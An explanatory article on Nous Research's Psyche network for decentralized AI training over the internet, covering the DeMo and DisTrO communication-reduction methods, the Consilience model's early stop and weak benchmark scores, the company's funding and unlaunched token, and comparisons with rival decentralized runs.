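# The Psyche Network: Nous Research's decentralized AI training and the Consilience model

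## What is Psyche, who built it and why?

Psyche is a system for training AI models on computers that are in many places, have different owners, and exchange results over ordinary internet connections. The computers coordinate through Solana, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers keep in step so that none can alter it alone. Nous Research, an American AI company, built Psyche and opened a test network in May 2025. The first model trained on that network was Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The test scores for Consilience date from about 1.2 trillion tokens into the run, or 6 percent of the plan. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, a post from around October 2025, Nous counted the run as proof that training over the internet works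 at this size, and moved on to other models.

### Why training usually happens in one building

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making a language model. The model takes in passages from a very large collection of text and predicts each next token. The training program measures the error and computes a gradient, the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce that error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with another batch of text, many thousands of times.

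One machine would take far too long over a large model, so developers put copies of the model on many machines at once. Call each participating machine, or group of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), a node. All the nodes start a step with identical copies. Each takes a different share of the batch and computes its own gradient, g. The nodes then send one another these gradients, average them, and all make the same change:

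w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here w is the parameters, N is the number of nodes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The minus sign is there because g, by convention, points toward larger error. Every node applies the same average, so the copies are identical again when the next step begins. N nodes can therefore process N shares of text in roughly the time one node needs to process one share.

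The difficulty is exchanging gradients between nodes. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so at two bytes an entry, a model with 15 billion parameters produces 30 gigabytes per node at every step. Links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits a second and can move that in about a second, while a one-gigabit internet line takes about four minutes. Nous's first public demonstration, in December 2024, trained a model of this size for more than 11,000 steps, according to the company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. Sending full gradients over a one-gigabit line, even once per step, would have added about a month of transfers, during which the GPUs would have sat idle. For Consilience, the wait would have been nearly eleven minutes a step.

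Nous addresses this with DisTrO, a family of low-communication training methods that builds on a published technique named DeMo. The company says DisTrO reduces the data exchanged by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would turn 30 gigabytes into 3 to 30 megabytes. Every node still has to hold and train a full copy of the model, and Nous sized Consilience to fit on one H/DGX, an Nvidia server with eight data-center GPUs. That is a small machine for a large AI company, but very few people have one at home.

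### Nous Research and the case for open models

According to Schwartz's *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (2025), Nous Research began in 2022, when a group of volunteers met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. It became a company in 2023. Its founders are Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). The volunteers took models whose weights (trained parameters) other companies had published for download, chiefly Meta's Llama and models from the French firm Mistral, and trained them further. This stage, called post-training, turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. They named the resulting models Hermes, and by January 2025 Nous Research counted more than 50 million downloads of the series.

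Nous Research says on its website that its mission is to advance human rights and freedoms by spreading open language models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". Its reasoning is mostly about power. In *Democratizing AI*, the launch post for the test network, the company argued that only large corporations can afford the computing power for advanced models, and that the models will therefore follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'". Alignment ordinarily means making an AI system act as people intend, and by putting the word in quotation marks the company questions whose intentions the models would follow.

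In November 2026, Nous Research added a less political argument. It wrote in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) that the leading laboratories share much the same worldview, so AI agents that depend on their models may "fail in a correlated way". Variety among models would then be a safeguard, regardless of whose values were better.

Post-training alone gives limited independence from the large firms. Hermes began from models that Meta and Mistral had chosen to publish, and either company could stop doing so. A group that wants its own base model has to do its own pretraining, which had required a data center. Nous meant Psyche to make pretraining possible without one.

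The usual objection to open models is that they can be misused. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, because anyone can keep a copy and retrain it. Nous, for example, made Arete-27B by post-training Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, to change its answers on political subjects. On Nous's own 803-question test, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's line fell from 22 percent to under 1 percent. That may be an improvement, but the same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusals to help with fraud or weapons, and a developer committed to "unrestricted" use has little ground to object. How much this matters depends on what the open model can do. A model weaker than those already free to download adds little danger, and the objection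 becomes stronger only as decentralized training approaches the best closed systems.

Distributing the hardware does not by itself distribute decisions about the model. For Consilience, Nous chose the architecture and the three text collections, left some less common languages out of one collection, and decided whose machines could join. In its launch post, Nous promised models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". In this first run, no single entity controlled the GPUs, but Nous made the choices that shape how a model behaves.

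### From DeMo to the Hermes agent

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Bowen Peng, Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team, publish DeMo |
| December 2024 | Nous trains a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from five providers |
| January 2025 | Nous announces Psyche |
| April 2025 | Nous raises $50 million, almost all of it from the investment firm Paradigm |
| May 2025 | The test network opens with Consilience |
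| About October 2025 | Nous turns from Consilience to smaller experiments and post-training |
| February 2026 | Nous releases the Hermes agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user |
| October 2026 | Nous announces a further $90 million, for a business version of the agent |
| November 2026 | Nous releases Arete-27B |

In the autumn of 2025, Nous Research described its change of direction as a move "from provability to performance". It planned to run ablations, comparison runs that vary one ingredient at a time, to find the best mixture of training text for a future foundation model. It also planned to use the network to post-train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The second plan led to Hermes 4.3, which Nous describes in its list of releases as "post-trained entirely on the Psyche network". This was a real use of the system, but Nous was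 again improving a model that a much larger company had pretrained, as it had when it started.

### Who supplies the machines and the money

The computing power for the December 2024 demonstration came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, all of them data-center operators or large pools of GPUs. The test network began as a permissioned system, in which Nous screened each provider. The company promised to make it permissionless later, open to anybody who follows the protocol. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, a software firm that helped develop Psyche and is unrelated to Lambda Labs, describes individuals contributing idle gaming PCs. But Schwartz reported in April 2025 that, although the method works on consumer GPUs, only people with access to data centers could take part at first. As late as October 2025, a visitor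 to Nous Research's forum who was building a home computer around a high-end gaming GPU asked "what are the odds" of contributing meaningfully.

The forum also had a May 2025 thread titled "Mining Pool Contributions". In cryptocurrency, members of a mining pool combine their resources and divide the proceeds. Neither the January announcement nor the launch post gives terms or amounts for such a pool, and its role alongside the approved providers is unclear.

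Psyche's code is public on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the Psyche Foundation's name, in a repository now titled "nousnet". The project's money has come through Nous, which raised about $20 million in seed rounds from investors including Distributed Global, North Island Ventures and Delphi Ventures. Paradigm, one of the largest investors in cryptocurrency businesses, followed with the $50 million round, much of which was intended for computing power.

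In July 2026, The Block relayed a TechCrunch report that Nous was in talks to raise at least $75 million. By October the figure was $90 million, which chief executive Dillon Rolnick confirmed in a note on the company's website, according to *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026). The investors now include Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12. Nous set out to loosen the hold of large corporations on AI, and some of those corporations are now shareholders. This need not change its models, but it sits awkwardly with the company's earlier language about "corporations and oligarchs".

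### The crypto token that has not appeared

Press accounts of the Paradigm deal gave a value of $1 billion, which Schwartz, citing an anonymous source, reported as a "token valuation". In crypto financing, this normally means the price investors pay for each crypto token multiplied by the number of tokens the company intends to issue. It is not the value of the company's shares, and no market can test it until the token trades. At that price, $50 million would buy 5 percent of the supply if all of the money went on tokens, but Schwartz did not report what mix of shares and tokens Paradigm received. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the talks of that July, gave $1 billion as the value of the whole company after the 2025 round. The Wall Street Journal's figure of $1.5 billion for the October 2026 round does refer to the company, so comparing it with the $1 billion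 token valuation does not show that Nous grew by half.

In July 2026, The Block still described the crypto token as "yet-to-launch", and Dina's account of the October round does not include it. Plans to pay contributors are not much further along. In January 2025, Nous wrote that "cryptographic incentive mechanisms" would motivate GPU owners. Three months later, Malhotra said the company had not yet chosen between its own crypto token and Solana's existing currency. The launch post does not specify a currency or a rate, and there is no public sign that any contributor has been paid through the network.

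A crypto token that is valued at a billion dollars but does not exist is the sort of thing that makes AI researchers wary of crypto projects. Malhotra acknowledged to Schwartz that the field has "a lot of room for grift". He said his team, though familiar with crypto (Quesnelle had been lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain company), had hesitated to add a blockchain until their research made distributed training possible. He argued that the project needs one for two reasons. It provides a means of payment, which lets people offer idle GPUs "less as a donation but more as a transaction". It is also designed to keep working when some participants are faulty or hostile, which should help keep out saboteurs who submit bad results to corrupt the model. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) adds that the ledger gives a permanent audit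 trail.

The payment argument is reasonable but untested, because no payments have been made. The security argument is weaker than it sounds. A blockchain ensures that everyone agrees on what the ledger contains, but it cannot verify that a gradient came from honest work. Nous Research conceded in its launch post that a practical way of verifying this "is still an open problem". The ledger holds the state of the run and its list of participants, not the gradients, so an audit trail based on it would show who took part and when, but not what they did to the model. A blockchain does provide a coordinator that no single operator can shut down or rewrite. That could be very useful in a permissionless network, but while Nous decides who may join, an ordinary server would do most of the same job.

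### Is Psyche still running?

Psyche is probably not in active use, though the evidence is indirect. As of May 2026, the newest Psyche post in *Updates & Announcements*, a section of Nous Research's forum, was "Psyche - Future Directions", dated 9 October 2025. A new forum section, *Psyche Network Training Runs*, was set up in February 2026, but the only run discussed there dates from March 2025, before the test network opened. Nous Research still listed Psyche among its releases in October 2026. A network of this kind can also sit unused for months without anyone switching it off, so the lack of news doesn't show that it has closed.

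Nous has shifted its attention to its Hermes agent. By Nous's count, people have copied the agent's code more than 24 million times since February, and the $90 million is for selling a version of it to businesses. Dina notes that the agent lets users choose which models it runs. Nous can therefore do well with models that others have pretrained, and has much less commercial reason to finish its own.

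## How does Psyche train a model over the internet?

Psyche's nodes send a small part of each update and keep the rest for later steps, so they avoid exchanging full gradients. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *DeMo* (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), and DisTrO builds on it.

### One step of DeMo

A gradient from a single batch of text is noisy, so most training programs smooth it. They keep a running total of past gradients, the momentum, in which older gradients gradually fade. Ordinary parallel training gives all nodes the same momentum. In DeMo, each node i keeps its own, mᵢ, and adds only its own gradient, gᵢ:

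mᵢ ← β × mᵢ + gᵢ

The number β sets how slowly old gradients fade. The main experiments used 0.999.

The node then cuts its momentum into blocks, typically grids of 64 by 64 numbers. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each block B. This is the operation behind JPEG image compression, and it rewrites the block as a sum of wave patterns:

C = P × B × Pᵀ

P is a fixed table of cosine values, and Pᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. C has 4,096 entries, as B does, and each entry (a coefficient) gives the strength of one wave pattern. The transform loses no information, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data either. The node reduces the data by sending the other nodes only the k largest coefficients in each block, perhaps 8 of the 4,096, with their positions.

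JPEG mostly keeps the slow, smooth waves because photographs consist largely of them. DeMo instead takes the largest coefficients, regardless of position. Nous Research explains that always favoring the same positions would bias training over time.

Every node averages the coefficients from all the nodes and reverses the transform, which gives an approximate combined momentum, M. In the version that Peng and colleagues tested, the node then changes the parameters as follows, leaving out a small term that pulls them toward zero:

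w_new = w_old − η × sign(M)

Here sign(M) keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so each parameter moves up or down by the same small amount.

Peng and colleagues tried skipping the transform and sending the largest entries of the momentum itself, but the model learned less well. A few raw entries change only a few parameters in a block, while a few cosine waves spread the change across all of it. Random patterns worked slightly better than cosines but required more computation.

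Finally, each node subtracts what it sent from its own momentum:

mᵢ ← mᵢ − α × (the sent coefficients, transformed back)

Suppose a block has coefficients of 10, 4 and 1, each message has room for one of them, and new gradients add nothing. Without subtraction, the node sends the 10 at every step and never sends the 4. With full subtraction (α = 1), the 10 drops to zero and the node sends the 4 next. With α = 0.2, the 10 shrinks by a fifth each time, to 8, then 6.4, and the node sends the 4 at the sixth step. In the experiments, training without subtraction was clearly worse, and 0.2 worked better than 1. The momentum also stores whatever the node has yet to send, so DeMo does not need the extra memory that earlier compression methods used for this.

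### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs. They compared DeMo with AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). In the AdamW runs, nodes exchanged full gradients. The table gives results for the larger model. The last three columns show the share of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and everyday physics.

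| Method | Sent per GPU per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,417 MB | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| DeMo, k = 32 | 110 MB | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 27.6 MB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

At k = 8, the volume of data sent falls 88-fold. The paper's headline figure of 85 comes from the smaller model. Keeping 8 of every 4,096 numbers reduces their count 512-fold, but the data volume falls by less because each coefficient must be sent with its position. The published volumes work out to about 12 bytes per coefficient, compared with 2 per gradient entry.

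At an upload speed of 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, a node needs about 4 seconds to send the 27.6 MB that DeMo requires at each step, and 322 seconds to send the 2,417 MB of full gradients. Over the experiment's roughly 24,000 steps, uploads alone would have taken about one day with DeMo and three months with full gradients.

The comparison slightly favors DeMo because AdamW ran at recommended learning rates, as searching for the best ones over the full run would have taken too much compute. In shorter runs of the 300-million-parameter model, the researchers searched widely for the best learning rates, and DeMo finished behind AdamW after the same number of steps. The paper's conclusion that there is "no noticeable slowdown in convergence" is therefore too strong. The difference hardly matters on a slow connection, where a slightly worse update that takes seconds to send is far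 better than one that takes five minutes.

The paper also includes a proof that DeMo converges, but the proof sets β in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. In a long training run, that β would be close to zero, while the experiments used 0.999, so the evidence for DeMo is experimental.

### Downloads, and the claim of 10,000

Besides uploading its own message, each node has to download one from every other node, so its download grows with the size of the network. With eight nodes at k = 8, each downloads 193 MB per step, which takes 26 seconds at 60 megabits a second. With 64 nodes the download is 1.7 GB, and with about 90 it is as large as a full gradient. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed DeMo for a small number of data centers rather than a network of gaming PCs. Each data center can train conventionally internally and act as one large node.

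Nous Research's claims for DisTrO are much larger than 85-fold. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, August 2024) described a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 32 H100s. The test showed an 857-fold reduction and a slightly lower final error than with AdamW. The researchers thought 1,000- to 3,000-fold reductions were possible in pretraining with careful settings, and gave 10,000-fold only for post-training and fine-tuning. Nous Research's January 2025 announcement dropped that distinction and claimed reductions of 1,000- to 10,000-fold "in every step of a training run".

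Even the 857-fold reduction depends on an unusual baseline. The report's baseline for conventional training is 74.4 GB received per node per step, which is 31 complete gradients of 2.4 GB, one from each of the other nodes. Data centers normally use all-reduce, which adds gradients together as they pass between machines, so a node can receive less than 5 GB. Compared with all-reduce, DisTrO's 86.8 MB is about a 54-fold reduction.

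For uploads alone, the lower end of the company's range is plausible. DeMo at k = 2 sends 351 times less data than AdamW with similar test scores, and Psyche makes those messages more than three times smaller. Neither paper has a pretraining result close to a 10,000-fold reduction.

### Psyche's two changes to the method

Psyche shrinks the data further by sending only each coefficient's sign, plus or minus, and its position. Nous Research says the sizes add practically no useful information. Its post gives no experiment to support this, but the idea is consistent with DeMo's final step, which also discards sizes.

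Psyche also lets nodes start the next step immediately, whereas in plain DeMo the GPUs sit idle while messages travel. An update from step 0 therefore travels during step 1 and takes effect in step 2. If computing takes c seconds and the transfer takes s, a step takes the longer of the two times instead of c + s. The drawback is that nodes compute each gradient on a model that is one update out of date.

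Nous Research expects this overlap to work better as models grow, because it says DisTrO's messages grow more slowly than the model. But in the DeMo experiments, when k was fixed, a model with 3.7 times as many parameters had messages 3.7 times as large. Computation per token grows at about the same rate, so the overlap works no better for larger models unless they can be trained with a smaller k.

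Psyche needs a fast connection. *Distributed AI Training at Global Scale*, a customer story from iroh, the maker of Psyche's networking software, gives the requirement as 1 gigabit per second per machine, down from 10, in runs of 30 to 50 nodes. A rough calculation shows why. At k = 8 with signs only, a model of Consilience's size would produce messages of about 300 MB. Each of 30 nodes would have to download 9 GB per step, which would take 72 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. The overlap hides that delay only if the GPUs have more than 72 seconds of work to do.

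### An epoch from start to finish

Psyche divides a training run into epochs of perhaps 500 steps each. (Elsewhere in machine learning, an epoch is one pass through the training data.) Nodes join and leave between epochs, so an owner can withdraw a machine at fairly short notice when more profitable work becomes available. Nous Research describes the following cycle.

The coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, waits until a minimum number of nodes have connected. During the next phase, warmup, the nodes download and load the latest saved copy of the model. They can get it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or layer by layer from one another. If too many nodes drop out, the coordinator goes back to waiting.

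When training begins, the coordinator supplies a random number that determines which text each node trains on. The nodes fetch their text, compute their updates and share them. The coordinator's random numbers also determine which nodes serve as witnesses, who confirm that other nodes' results arrived. The witnesses send short proofs to the coordinator, and then the next training step begins.

The cycle ends with cooldown, in which some of the nodes save and upload the model. Cooldown starts when the epoch is complete, or earlier if too few nodes remain or too few witnesses report. If a node crashes midway, the run continues. Other nodes notify the coordinator when they lose contact with it. After enough of these reports, the coordinator removes the node and has the remaining nodes redo the training on its share of the text.

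### What the blockchain holds and what it does not

The blockchain carries very little of this traffic. The coordinator stores the state of the run, the list of participants, and the random numbers used to make the assignments. It also receives the witnesses' proofs and the web address of the latest saved model. Copying bulk data to every computer that keeps the ledger would be wasteful, and one of the test network's goals was to minimize blockchain transactions.

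The updates travel directly between nodes, through iroh's software. When a node finishes a result, it announces it in a short message that spreads from neighbor to neighbor. The message includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so other nodes can download the file and check that it is the one announced. Home and office firewalls usually block incoming connections, but two nodes can get through by contacting each other at the same moment, which Nous Research says works about 90 percent of the time.

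The rest of the traffic goes through relay servers. Nous uses five, according to iroh, and the company behind iroh hosts them. Encryption prevents a relay from reading the updates, but some nodes would lose contact if the relays went down.

In October 2025, Nous Research wrote that Psyche's runs proceed with "no human intermediary". That is a fair description of how the coordinator assigns text and moves a run from one phase to the next, but not of admission to the test network.

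### What a witness can attest

Witnesses compress their reports with a Bloom filter, which records the items in a set. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each result that arrives, the witness uses several hash functions to turn the result into positions in the row, then changes those positions to 1. The coordinator can later look up a result by applying the same functions. If any of the positions holds a 0, the witness did not record that result. If all hold 1s, it probably did, though other results may have set the same positions by chance.

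Accepting that small uncertainty saves a lot of space. A filter of 1,000 bits with seven hash functions can record 100 results in 125 bytes, and would wrongly show a missing result as present about 0.8 percent of the time. A plain list of 100 fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, would take 3,200 bytes.

Nous Research assigns witnesses to check the "liveness and correctness" of other nodes. A Bloom filter can help only with liveness, because it can show that a node shared a file but not whether the file contains a real update or random numbers.

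### Checking the work itself

Nous proposes to catch dishonest nodes by duplicating some of the work, whereas the rival Covenant project scores participants. A second node would train on the same text, and the system would compare the two results. Honest nodes would fail a test that required an exact match, because computers round their arithmetic and the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs differ in how they order and round such operations, and training repeats them billions of times.

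DisTrO makes the comparison harder because nodes' copies of the model differ slightly, and a small difference can change which coefficients are in the top k. What a node sends also depends on momentum left over from earlier steps, which at β = 0.999 can reach back about a thousand steps. A checker with different leftover momentum could compute nearly the same gradient and still send different coefficients. The launch post does not explain how a checker would allow for this.

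Nous therefore wants to measure how much honest nodes' results normally differ and flag anything outside that range. Its post names three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number in either. If two nodes each pick 8 positions and have 6 in common, the index is 6/10. It ignores order, so an attacker could shuffle the values.
- Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Nous warns that an attacker could make differences cancel out. Absolute differences cannot cancel, but an attacker could hide a large change to a few entries within a total that looks normal.
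- Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two lists differ. Nous says it may miss shuffled results that change few positions.

Nous Research argues that the three measures compensate for one another's weaknesses, but they probably do so less well when nodes send only signs. If two nodes pick the same positions, every disagreement is then between a plus and a minus, so the Manhattan distance is twice the Hamming distance.

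Setting the limits is the harder problem, because strict limits would reject honest nodes, while loose ones would let an attacker nudge the model at every step for thousands of steps. Nous wrote in 2025 that empirical study was still needed to determine how far such nudges could steer a model. In a permissionless network, an expelled cheat could also return under a new identity, because nodes generate their own. Both problems are less pressing on the test network because Nous screens participants.

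There is little sign of progress on these problems since the test network opened. Nous Research's October 2025 post described substantial improvements to the code, mainly support for more kinds of models and training, but did not mention verification. In March 2026, the home page of Psyche's documentation still used the future tense, saying that the system "will ensure" a coherent model without trust between participants. As of late July 2026, the launch post still described practical verification as unsolved.

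## What did Consilience and the other runs achieve?

Psyche can train large models over the internet, but it has not yet pretrained a good one. Consilience stopped at 6 percent of its planned training and scored worse than much smaller models. Psyche did better when it post-trained Hermes 4.3. A rival network, Covenant, has since pretrained a larger and far stronger model.

### The 15-billion-parameter demonstration

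The December 2024 run trained a model similar in design to Meta's Llama for about 11,000 steps. Nous Research reports that adding nodes during the run sped up training and that failures of individual nodes had no effect. In a conventional run, losing one machine usually halts the whole job.

Nous also announced that the model's loss curve matched or beat that of centralized training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10 percent, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5 percent.

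A falling loss curve shows that the model is learning, but the comparison with a data center is useful only if the centralized run was set up well, since a run with badly chosen settings is easy to beat. Two curves that coincide for 11,000 steps can separate later, and models with similar losses can differ on tests of knowledge or reasoning. Nous Research's January 2025 announcement includes no test scores for the model, so the demonstration is better evidence that the training system works than that it produces a good model.

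### Consilience's plan and its early end

Consilience was a much bigger run. Developers estimate training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The full plan called for 6 × 40 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All 40 billion parameters count because the model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter to process each token.

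Nous took another part of the design, multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, which normally requires the model to store a long list of numbers for every earlier token. Latent attention saves memory by storing a short compressed list instead. Nous cites research showing that this design can represent everything that Llama's version of attention can, and more. Being able to represent more doesn't guarantee a better model after the same training.

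The training text was to come from three collections:

- FineWeb, mostly English web pages, with 14 trillion tokens
- FineWeb-2, web pages in other languages, with 4 trillion
- The Stack v2, computer code, with about 0.2 trillion tokens repeated to make 1 trillion

These add up to 19 trillion, so the 20 trillion is presumably rounded. Nous wanted a model that represented "the entirety of the creative output of humanity", so it passed over collections that developers choose mainly to raise test scores. It also left out annealing, a final stage in which a model trains on high-quality text while its learning rate (the size of each change) falls quickly. Nous thought annealing might limit creativity, but promised an annealed version later.

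According to Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto investment firm, the loss jumped a handful of times during the run. Nous went back to the last healthy copy of the model and added a rule that skips any update whose loss or gradient size is several standard deviations from the average. The rule came from OLMo, a conventionally trained model, so such jumps also happen in conventional training.

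The copy of Consilience that outsiders have tested was trained on 1.2 trillion of the planned 20 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Psyche Foundation last updated it on Hugging Face on 14 August 2025. If training ran from the mid-May launch until then, it averaged about 150,000 tokens per second, and the remaining 18.8 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four more years at that rate. Nous would have needed many more machines to finish in a reasonable time.

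Nous Research gave a different reason, though both explanations can be true. It presented the run as a successful proof and wrote that it cared most about producing "high quality intelligence".

Nous has probably not resumed the run. Its forum listed no thread about a restart up to the end of January 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a report on the rival model from Covenant AI, still called Consilience "ongoing" in March 2026, but its tests used the copy from August 2025.

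### How good was Consilience?

Lidin and colleagues ran seven standard multiple-choice tests on Consilience and several other models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. INTELLECT-1 is a 10-billion-parameter model that, like Consilience, was trained over the internet, in this case by the startup Prime Intellect. Meta trained the two LLaMA-2 models in data centers.

| Test | Guessing | Consilience 40B | INTELLECT-1 10B | LLaMA-2 7B | Covenant 72B | LLaMA-2 70B |
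|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

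On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Consilience did no better than guessing. It trailed INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, although INTELLECT-1 has a quarter as many parameters and used about a fifth as much training compute. The smaller LLaMA-2, from 2023, also beat Consilience on every test with less than a third of the compute.

A shortage of training text does not explain this, since INTELLECT-1 trained on 1 trillion tokens and Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion, both slightly fewer than Consilience. But stopping early may still have hurt Consilience, because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and a model's scores tend to improve as its parameters settle. Consilience stopped six percent of the way through its plan, when the rate would normally still be near its maximum.

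The missing annealing stage probably cost Consilience some points on MMLU. Annealing Covenant-72B on 14.2 billion tokens raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 but changed none of the other six scores by more than 0.8. A change that small could not close a 16-point gap on ARC-Easy. However, Covenant had already lowered its learning rate before annealing began, so its before-and-after scores mostly reflect the better text and are of little use for estimating what Consilience lost by never lowering its rate.

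The choice of training text is another likely cause. About a fifth of the planned mixture was in languages other than English, while all seven tests are in English. Consilience was also 14 to 16 points behind INTELLECT-1 on the two ARC tests of school science, but only 1.3 points behind on PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks. One would expect roughly this pattern from a model trained on plenty of ordinary web pages and relatively little text resembling a textbook. Covenant-72B, by contrast, trained mainly on DCLM, a web collection filtered for quality.

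DisTrO itself might also have hurt Consilience's performance. The published comparisons between DeMo and AdamW stop at 1 billion parameters, and Nous did not train a model with the same design on the same text in a data center for comparison. Training over the internet is not a good explanation by itself, since INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had the same limitation.

A competitor ran these tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "not fully controlled". Their usual testing software could not run Consilience, so they used a different program for it. For INTELLECT-1, they had to turn on a marker at the start of each text to match how the model was trained, but they mention no such adjustment for Consilience. A wrong setting could have lowered Consilience's scores, but it can hardly explain the whole result, because a badly misconfigured model would not have scored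 76 on PIQA.

The text and the unfinished learning-rate schedule seem the most likely causes. If so, the scores are weak evidence against DisTrO. But the cause hardly matters to anyone who wanted a model to build on, because better and much smaller models had been free to download since 2023.

### From small experiments to Hermes 4.3

Nous Research changed its mind about training text within months. In May 2025 it dismissed "the benchmaxxing game", but in October it was combining what it called the best open collections, including DCLM, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, and sets of code and mathematics. That autumn, the Psyche Foundation's page listed six 4-billion-parameter models whose names correspond to different mixtures. One used only the filtered FineWeb and another only DCLM. The other four combined the two, and some added PDF documents, code, or code and mathematics.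 Nous ran these ablations to prepare for a large run, which does not seem to have followed. A year later, it built Arete-27B on Alibaba's Qwen.

Psyche's best result is Hermes 4.3, a post-trained version of ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says the company trained the model twice, first conventionally with AdamW and then with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers connected by the open internet. The Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens per second. The nodes exchanged all their messages while the GPUs were computing, so by Nous's account the run was about as fast as centralized training. The Psyche version scored higher than the conventionally trained one on a set of tests, and Nous published both models with their results.

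This is a much better experiment than the Consilience comparison because both versions began from the same base model. But it changed the optimizer and the network at once. Slower connections do not improve a model, so any advantage of the Psyche version must come from DisTrO, a difference in settings, or chance. A third run, using DisTrO inside one data center, would separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the network. Repeating each run several times would show how much scores vary by chance. Nous says earlier runs gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it gives no details of them in its post.

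The experiment shows that post-training over Psyche did no visible harm to a model of this size. It doesn't show whether DisTrO pretrains large models well, because both versions had already learned most of what they knew in ByteDance's training. A weakness in DisTrO that slowed learning from scratch might have little visible effect in post-training.

### Prime Intellect and DiLoCo

Other groups have tried different ways around the same bottleneck. The table compares the largest pretraining runs by four of these groups, with compute again estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

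| Run | Published | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous) | 2025 | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | July 2026 | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone who passed admission checks |

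Prime Intellect used DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. DeMo sends a small message at every step, whereas DiLoCo sends a large one rarely. Each node i starts from the same parameters, w_start, and trains alone for many steps until it reaches its own version, wᵢ. The nodes then exchange and average their total changes:

Δᵢ = w_start − wᵢ

w_new = w_start − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

If α is 1, this averages the nodes' models. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts communication 500-fold.

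The drawback is that the nodes' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase loses the same share, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a data center for the same result.

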